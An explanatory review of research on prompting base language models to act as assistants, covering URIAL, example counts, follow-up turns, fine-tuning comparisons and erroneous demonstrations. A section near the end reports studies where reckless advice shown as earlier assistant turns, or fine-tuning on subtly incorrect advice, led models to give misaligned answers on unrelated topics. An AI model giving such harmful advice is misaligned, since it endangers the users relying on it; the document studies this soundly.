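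Lin and colleagues used temperature 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15 with URIAL, whereas MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by topic and has no penalty. Zhao and colleagues varied these settings and found that the URIAL settings alone brought Mistral's score to 6.61, compared with 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. The base model's score depended strongly on temperature, but with URIAL it was stable except when sampling was least restricted. The tuned model scored about the same with all settings.

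A base model's most probable continuation can therefore be a reasonable answer even if sampling often produces something else. The examples make good replies more reliable, and a comparison at temperature 0 misses much of this benefit. At that setting, the scores with no examples and with three correct ones also differ by only about half a point, so the shares of 89% and 83% depend on small differences.

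The examples matter much more on AlpacaEval 2.0. These are the win rates with randomly chosen SkillMix examples, in percent.

| Examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 15.5 |

A single example quadruples Mistral's win rate. Repeating the mismatch test on this benchmark would give the conditions more room to differ.

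### The plateau and the first ten tokens

On MT-Bench, first-turn scores rose with the number of random examples up to 10 to 30, then levelled off. Llama's score fell slightly with more than 100. Higher scores were possible, since the tuned version of the same model scored 8.27. Other researchers, by contrast, have found that models benefit from many more examples on tasks such as translation and summarisation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model can infer the style of the replies from its prompt but gets too weak a signal to learn much else.

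*Take Off the Training Wheels* gives a more direct reason to expect a plateau. The researchers let a base model write the first ten tokens of a reply with examples in the prompt, then removed the examples and let it finish. They measured how often a judge preferred the reply to one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Base model | No examples | Examples throughout | Examples for ten tokens |
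|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.7% | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 33.7% | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.3% | 62.0% | 62.8% |

Ten tokens can hold an opening such as "Hello! Here are some common types of", but not much information from the examples. Most of the benefit must therefore come from how the reply begins, after which the model continues in the same manner. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that adding URIAL to the prompt changed Mistral's predicted probabilities mainly in the first few tokens of a reply.

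Some qualities of a reply still depend on the examples after the first ten tokens. When the examples were removed at that point, the depth of Llama-2-13B's answers fell from 4.37 to 3.60 on a five-point scale. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* also reports that its full method, which adds a vector taken from the examples, often did badly on requests for lists. The examples had more influence at the start of each list item, so they matter at several points in a list.

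### Follow-up questions

More URIAL examples improved Mistral's first replies but made its replies to follow-up questions worse. Each example contains only one question and one answer, so none of them shows an assistant using earlier turns to understand a follow-up such as "Now make it shorter."

Lin and colleagues presented a case study in which URIAL handled a longer conversation, but a case study can't show how often this works. Zhao and colleagues measured how well URIAL handled such conversations, and also tried adding a follow-up question and answer, written by GPT-4o, to the examples. The table shows the scores for the second reply.

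| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL, each example extended to two turns | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL plus three two-turn examples, under separate headings | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Tuned model, no examples | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best prompt closes somewhat less than half of URIAL's gap to the tuned Mistral model and somewhat more than half of its gap to the tuned Llama model. Adding six two-turn examples worked no better than adding three. This again looks like task recognition, since a few example conversations are enough to change what kind of conversation the model continues.

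### The gap to tuned models

The scores below are averages over both turns. The tuned models are the developers' own versions, which usually had far more training than a prompt could replace.

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

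Llama-3-70B scores lower with URIAL than the older Llama-2-70B. If the examples only brought out what a base model can already do, one would expect the newer model to score higher. Lin and colleagues developed URIAL on the older models, and the best examples may differ from model to model. When Zhao and colleagues gave other models the extra examples they had found for Mistral, the results were mixed.

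About three quarters of the gap for Llama-3-70B comes from the second turn. The gap is widest in coding, mathematics and extraction, at about 3.5 points each, and narrowest in science and technology, at about 1 point. A judge can check the answers in the three widest categories, and a pleasant style can't make up for a wrong result.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on SkillMix, with as few as 3 examples and as many as 4,000. For Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning gave nearly the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving beyond that. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt.

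The methods differed more clearly on the second turn. Adding more SkillMix examples, all single-turn, improved the fine-tuned models' follow-up answers but worsened those of the prompted models. Prompted models seem to imitate the format of the examples more closely, whereas fine-tuned models generalise beyond it. The quality of the examples also mattered, since those from another dataset, Evol-Instruct, led to lower scores with both methods.

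Similar scores don't imply a similar mechanism. After fine-tuning on just three examples, Mistral's token probabilities differed from the base model's throughout the reply, not only at the beginning. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) likewise found that in-context learning and fine-tuning produce distinct patterns of activation. Training models to reproduce the activations from in-context learning before fine-tuning them made their answers more accurate and better calibrated.

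*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a model on answers alone, without the instructions, still produces a model that follows instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses the same method to study what models had already learned in pretraining. Such training makes answer-like text more probable but never shows which answer fits which instruction, so the model must already know that from pretraining. This is also the simplest explanation for the good scores when the prompt contains only answers.

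The two methods also seem to benefit from similar examples. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) selected examples that made a range of difficult tasks easier when placed in the prompt. Models fine-tuned on these examples, which made up 10% of the data, did better than models fine-tuned on all of it in nearly every evaluation.

### Errors in facts and reasoning

A random answer from the same category doesn't address the question at all. Someone writing a prompt is more likely to include an answer that addresses the question but contains a factual error. No one seems to have directly tested the effect of such answers on base models prompted as assistants yet.

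The closest evidence comes from reasoning problems. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models such as Llama-3.1-8B worked solutions that contained deliberate errors. For school mathematics, they either replaced the final answers with random numbers or swapped the operators in the steps, so that "+" became "−". Neither change made much difference with four or five examples, but either one cut accuracy by roughly half with 40.

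They also used a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. Accuracy fell fastest on this task, where they reversed the yes-or-no answers, because the model could learn the reversal. Random numbers follow no rule it could learn, so the loss in mathematics must have another cause. Perhaps the model inferred that the final answers in this text don't follow from the steps.

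*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that adding noise to four or eight worked solutions rarely hurt Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. This agrees with the results for small numbers of examples but doesn't rule out harm from 40 noisy ones.

Correct examples can also mislead a model. In a case from *From Harm to Help* (2025), a reasoning model saw a solution that split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with similar sums. It then applied that idea to a divisibility problem that used the same digits but required different reasoning. The risk is greatest when an example shares much of its wording with the new question.

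In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, all the edited examples are correct. The researchers negated film reviews and updated the labels, for instance, or added irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems. Its percentages are the shares of edited examples, not of correctly labelled ones, so the accuracies given earlier for its Llama and Qwen models don't measure the effect of wrong labels. On ordinary film reviews, accuracy fell as the share of negated examples grew, in some cases below the accuracy with no examples. The researchers suggest that a model may pick up the negation as part of the pattern and apply it to reviews that don't need it.

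In fine-tuning, the order of the steps in a solution can matter more than whether each step is correct. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that deleting, inserting or shuffling steps in the training solutions harmed the model far more than changing the content within steps.

### Harmful advice in the examples

The content of demonstration answers matters most when it shows what sort of assistant is speaking. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave tuned models eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked about unrelated subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers than when the same text appeared as documents to consult.

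With an explicit request to continue in the same manner, 54% of replies were misaligned after harmful documents and none were after safe documents of the same length. So the effect required both harmful content and a reason to imitate it. This matches the earlier persona experiment, in which only the content of the answers identified the character. However, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 didn't show the effect, and most of the smaller open models refused or became incoherent.

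Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in areas such as health and law led to misaligned answers outside those areas too, even when the errors were subtle. Errors that hardly change a model's style can therefore still change its behaviour, at least after thousands of training examples.

### Advice for prompt writers

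When a base model is given only a few examples, the style of the answers deserves the most work, but every answer should clearly match its question. Isolated factual errors are probably less harmful than mismatched answers, though the evidence for this is indirect. Checking the answers for accuracy becomes more important when there are dozens of examples, and for any example that closely resembles the questions users will ask.

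If users will ask follow-up questions, some examples should have two turns. If the assistant must refuse certain requests, the prompt should include an example refusal, especially for smaller models. Text that the model should consult but not imitate should go in a document rather than an earlier assistant turn. A tuned model may need no general examples, since even correct ones lowered the tuned Mistral's score.

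### A small test to separate the mechanisms

A better version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment would start with a pool of good question-answer pairs, chosen without looking at test scores. The experimenter would randomly draw sets of 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 pairs and present each set in three forms: the answers alone, the questions with answers to other questions in the same category, and the correct pairs. With five draws at each size and 80 test questions, the experiment would require 6,000 replies per model. The answers should not restate their questions, and the judge should score separately whether a reply addresses the question and how good it is.

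If the examples only help the model recognise an assistant, correct pairs should do about as well as answers alone at every model size, but if the model learns from the pairs, their advantage should grow with size. The mismatched pairs test whether any advantage comes merely from having questions in the prompt. When a model given mismatched pairs still addresses the question, its reply should be about as good as with correct pairs if the examples only aid recognition, but increasingly worse at larger sizes if the model learns from them.

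A growing advantage could still mean that correct pairs help the model recognise a better kind of assistant. To rule this out, the experimenter can add a rule the model could not have learned in pretraining. For example, answers could end in "foo" if the question contains "please" and in "bar" if it doesn't, with the two endings randomly reassigned for each prompt. The model can't infer this rule from answers alone or from mismatched pairs, so with those it should choose the right ending only half the time. If it does better with correct pairs, and improves as their number grows, it is learning from the pairing.

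The two measurements can also give different results. A model might learn the endings from correct pairs but otherwise reply no better than it does when shown answers alone. Such a model would be capable of task learning, but its behaviour as an assistant would come mainly from task recognition.
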